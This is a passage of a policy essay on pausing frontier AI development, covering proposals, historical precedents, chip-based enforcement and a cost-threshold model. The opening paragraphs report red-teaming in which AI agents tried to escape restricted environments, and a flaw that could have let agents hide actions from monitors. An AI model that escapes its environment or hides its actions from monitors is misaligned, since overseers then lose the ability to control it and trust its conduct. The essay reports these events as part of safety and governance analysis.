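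OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool, and the company fixed those affecting its own systems. The pause therefore served the purpose of a temporary halt by producing better controls.

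The earlier two-week pause had not been enough, though, and OpenAI alone decided when each pause had achieved its purpose. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

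A company that pauses alone bears all the expense and delay itself. OpenAI described great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that the expanded monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company can absorb a two-week pause. But if OpenAI had concluded that it needed two years, its competitors would have overtaken it, and even a well-intentioned company would probably abandon a pause under that pressure.

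### Brakes first, stopping later

For that reason, several recent proposals call for creating the means to stop AI development before calling for a halt. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, uses "capability restraint" to mean our ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. He thinks the case is especially strong for having that ability in reserve, which he calls "building the brakes". Someone who admits that humanity might need to slow AI down to survive, but opposes any preparation for doing so, is in effect planning to die if that need arises.

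This is a good argument for having the ability to halt a technology, but it offers less guidance on when to use it. It also assumes that the ability itself does no harm, which Carlsmith doubts. A government or group of governments that can stop all advanced AI training can also choose who may continue, so he worries that restraint could concentrate power. He also worries about losing ground to authoritarian states, and about clumsy restrictions that provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

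The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for more than two decades, also wants governments to be able to stop dangerous AI work on demand, and expects that they will need to. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) call the technical, legal and institutional machinery for this an "Off Switch". They use "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until researchers have "justified confidence" that they can resume without risking catastrophe, which could take decades. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the Off Switch, since the monitoring it involves would also help against terrorists.

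Barnett and Scher compare the halt with three alternatives: a race led by the American government, light regulation like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. In their own judgement, the risk of losing control is low under the halt and medium or high under the others. They also describe the halt as difficult to implement and incomplete as a strategy, and they give it a medium risk of locking in a bad political order.

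The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it published a stronger statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, were among the first to sign. The proposed halt is narrow in one sense, because it leaves existing AI alone, and it puts the burden of proof entirely on developers.

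Amodei had thought the 2023 proposal made little sense. In his September essay, he explains that researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the models of that time because they were too weak, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. So the best time for a pause is when systems are capable enough for researchers to learn from but still too weak for their misbehaviour to be catastrophic.

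By July 2026, many of the people whose work a halt would stop were asking for a way to slow it down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed. The letter says that each company and country is under intense pressure against slowing down unilaterally, and that the world may need the option to buy time, but it doesn't ask for a pause.

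The number of insiders who signed the letter is decent evidence that the companies cannot be relied on to stop when they should. However, signing commits the insiders to very little. They would lose nothing until someone ordered a halt, and the letter does not specify who would do so or on what evidence. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only if it were international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

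The first official response was milder than the letter. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord consists of ordinary controls, and a company could violate it without breaking the law.

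Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, went further in November and called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He used to favour narrow technical rules, but he says AI companies blocked them for years, so he now wants "a more blunt intervention". Under his proposal, companies could still sell their existing models and train narrow ones, such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. During the pause, they would make existing models more reliable and help repair weak points in critical infrastructure.

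Hendrycks's exemptions reduce H, the loss from halting, since patients and businesses would keep today's AI and lose only future improvements. Some of those improvements might be large, and a cure that only a more capable general model could find would have to wait. His plan would also use the halt to work on ordinary controls. Its weakness is that it relies on the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to danger and was chosen partly because inspectors can see it.

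### Would anyone else stop?

Advocates of a halt ask whether ordinary controls will work in practice, with careless staff and reluctant companies. The chance that a halt holds (*s* in the threshold model) deserves the same scrutiny as the chance that controls fail (*f*).

The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 is a discouraging precedent for a temporary halt. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, at first for a year, while they tried to negotiate a treaty. They reached no treaty during the pause and had no agreed way to check on one another. France, which had not joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, with dozens of tests in about ten weeks, including the largest explosion ever made. It had evidently been preparing during the pause. The United States resumed testing two weeks after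 the Soviet Union did.

Two years later the same three countries signed a narrower treaty. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Countries went on testing bombs underground for decades, so the treaty did little to stop the arms race, but it sharply reduced radioactive fallout. The three countries banned only what they could verify, which suggests determining what AI work an outsider could detect before deciding what to ban.

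The Biological Weapons Convention is a worse example from biology. It came into force a month after Asilomar, with no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors, and Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar. But their government was secretly building an enormous weapons programme that used the new genetic engineering, and the West learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The pause had worked among scientists who published their results, but it did not restrain a military that kept its work secret. Any agreement on AI that relies on companies' publications and promises would also fail to restrain secret work.

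In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but this leaves the company to judge the evidence against its own product.

He does, however, want laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself, which seems inconsistent with calling a pause infeasible. A speed limit would also need inspectors, and their job might be harder. Carlsmith points out that simply halting progress, which he calls "red-lighting", is easier to design than a system that also approves each new step. To approve a step, an international body would have to evaluate the model, and countries would probably have to share algorithms they want to keep secret. Inspectors enforcing a halt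 would only have to find out whether anyone is training models. But a speed limit has one practical advantage, because companies and countries that are still making progress have less reason to cheat.

Whoever sets the limit will also favour somebody. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Slowing everyone down would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei would address this by placing evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He also says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law does not normally let rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

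China has little reason to trust the proposal so far, since Amodei wants both cooperation with China on safety and export controls on its chips. The headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites the industry's competing incentives as a reason to doubt that a slowdown will happen.

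The best reply is that loss of control changes the incentives. An extra nuclear weapon stayed under the command of the country that built it. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a superintelligent AI would obey nobody, they would see nothing to gain by building it first, and they could want a halt without trusting the United States. But both governments would have to believe this, and the evidence reviewed so far leaves even experts in the same company disagreeing. An incident hotline between the two governments, which Amodei's essay mentions, is a small start, because each side needs to hear about the other's accidents before both can draw the same conclusion from them.

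### Chips, algorithms and surveillance

On the panel where Hendrycks proposed his pause, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". If a halt meant checking what everyone does on every computer, he would be right, and the harm from that surveillance would belong in H along with the lost benefits.

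Enforcing a halt on advanced AI would not currently require a surveillance state. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of power. One company in Taiwan makes most of the best chips, using machines that only one Dutch firm sells. Governments could count the chips as they leave the factory and inspect the buildings that house large numbers of them. International inspectors already visit private chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons, and few people consider that a surveillance state.

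Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical bottleneck for AI comparable to enriched uranium, while Carlsmith considers chips a significant source of leverage. They are mostly discussing different tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan are discussing how to keep existing abilities away from criminals, who can download a model that nobody can then recall and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Chips give much better control over who trains the next, more capable generation, so a halt enforced through them would do more to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse.

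Better algorithms will gradually weaken that control. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a dangerous model that took 100,000 chips to train when the halt began would take 12,500 after two years and about 1,600 after four. Inspectors can hardly miss a building that holds 100,000 chips, but 1,600 would fit in an ordinary commercial building. To enforce the halt, governments would have to watch ever smaller groups of computers, and the halt would come to resemble what Hodak described.

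Progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers need large computers to test many of their ideas. Governments could also try to restrict the research itself. Carlsmith thinks that would be much harder, because nobody can count ideas the way they can count chips, and banning people from publishing or discussing algorithms would damage free inquiry far more than inspecting data centres would.

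A halt based on chips is therefore more likely to hold for two years than for twenty. Advocates of a temporary halt can reasonably say that the method needs to work only for as long as the safety research takes, but advocates of a permanent one have to explain what they would do once chips no longer revealed violations.

### Less proof for a shorter halt?

Some laws require less evidence for a temporary stop than for a permanent one. The US Food and Drug Administration can put a drug trial on hold without showing that the drug is dangerous, if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. The agency must explain its reasons within 30 days and respond within 30 days of receiving the company's full answer. World trade rules similarly let a country provisionally restrict a food or plant when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided that it looks for better evidence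 and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time.

Under the threshold model, a temporary halt can meet a lower standard than a permanent one, but only if it removes enough of the danger relative to its cost. In the earlier example, a permanent halt cost 20 and was worthwhile if controls had more than a 22% chance of failing. Suppose a one-year halt costs 1 and developers use the year well enough to remove a quarter of the danger. That halt would be worthwhile if controls had more than about a 4% chance of failing. If developers learned so little that the year removed only 2% of the danger, the threshold would be 56%, and the short halt would need stronger evidence than the permanent one.

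A pause is therefore not automatically the cautious choice. Its advocates have to explain what people will do with the time and why that should improve controls. Berg's group could do this because biologists knew roughly how to contain microbes and needed time to agree on the details. OpenAI could too, because it was looking for weaknesses in its own network. The answer is much less clear for aligning a superintelligence, because researchers do not yet know which method will work.

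Opponents can reply that people call a halt "temporary" just to get it started. The calculation can include the risk that it becomes permanent. If the one-year halt has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, its average cost rises from 1 to 2.9, it also prevents somewhat more danger, and the threshold rises from 4% to about 10%. With a 50% chance, the threshold is about 19%. The risk of permanence is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence. If the risk is high, it can justify asking for nearly as much as a permanent halt would need, but in this example never more.

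### When a pause does not end

Past pauses give some idea of how large that risk is.

| What stopped | Meant to last | Actually lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment, 1974 | Until scientists understood the hazards or had adequate containment | About seven months |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 | One year at first, during treaty talks | Nearly three years, then collapsed |
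| Higher-risk gene-splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | Three months | About seven months |
| New nuclear power plants in California, 1976 | Until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of the waste | Still in force in 2025 |
| Experiments making bird flu more transmissible, 2012 | 60 days | About a year |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | Until the government had a policy for reviewing it | About three years |
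| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Until the company had closed the gap and tested for others | Less than two weeks |

These well-known cases are not a fair sample, but all three halts with a planned length ran past it. Most still ended within a few years. California's did not, because the people who wanted to restart could not meet the condition for restarting. Electricity companies could design a safer reactor, but they could not make the federal government settle on a site for nuclear waste. By contrast, the biologists who wanted to resume their experiments in 1974 could design the containment themselves.

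The halt proposed in the October 2025 statement risks becoming permanent, because ending it requires scientific consensus and public support. AI companies can do safety research, but they cannot produce either of these by themselves, and scientists may never agree about a system that nobody is allowed to build. The statement's supporters might accept this, on the grounds that a technology that could kill everyone should stay halted until people agree that it won't. They would then need the stronger evidence that a permanent halt requires. Hendrycks's indefinite pause has a similar problem, because he proposes no end date.

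A better condition would specify the tests a safeguard must pass and assign the judging to someone who neither sells AI nor campaigns against it. A halt could also expire on a fixed date unless a legislature voted to renew it. For a danger like extinction, though, automatic expiry is also hazardous, because a deadlocked legislature could let the halt lapse while the safeguards were still failing their tests.

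The way a halt ends also affects how dangerous the technology is afterwards. Carlsmith worries about "overhangs", in which progress builds up during a halt and then arrives all at once. If factories kept making AI chips and the world's supply doubled each year, the first training run after a two-year halt could use four times as much computing power as the last one before. Developers would skip the intermediate models, which they could have learned from safely. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production during the halt or by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages. Raising it in stages would require the approval system that Carlsmith considers so hard to build.
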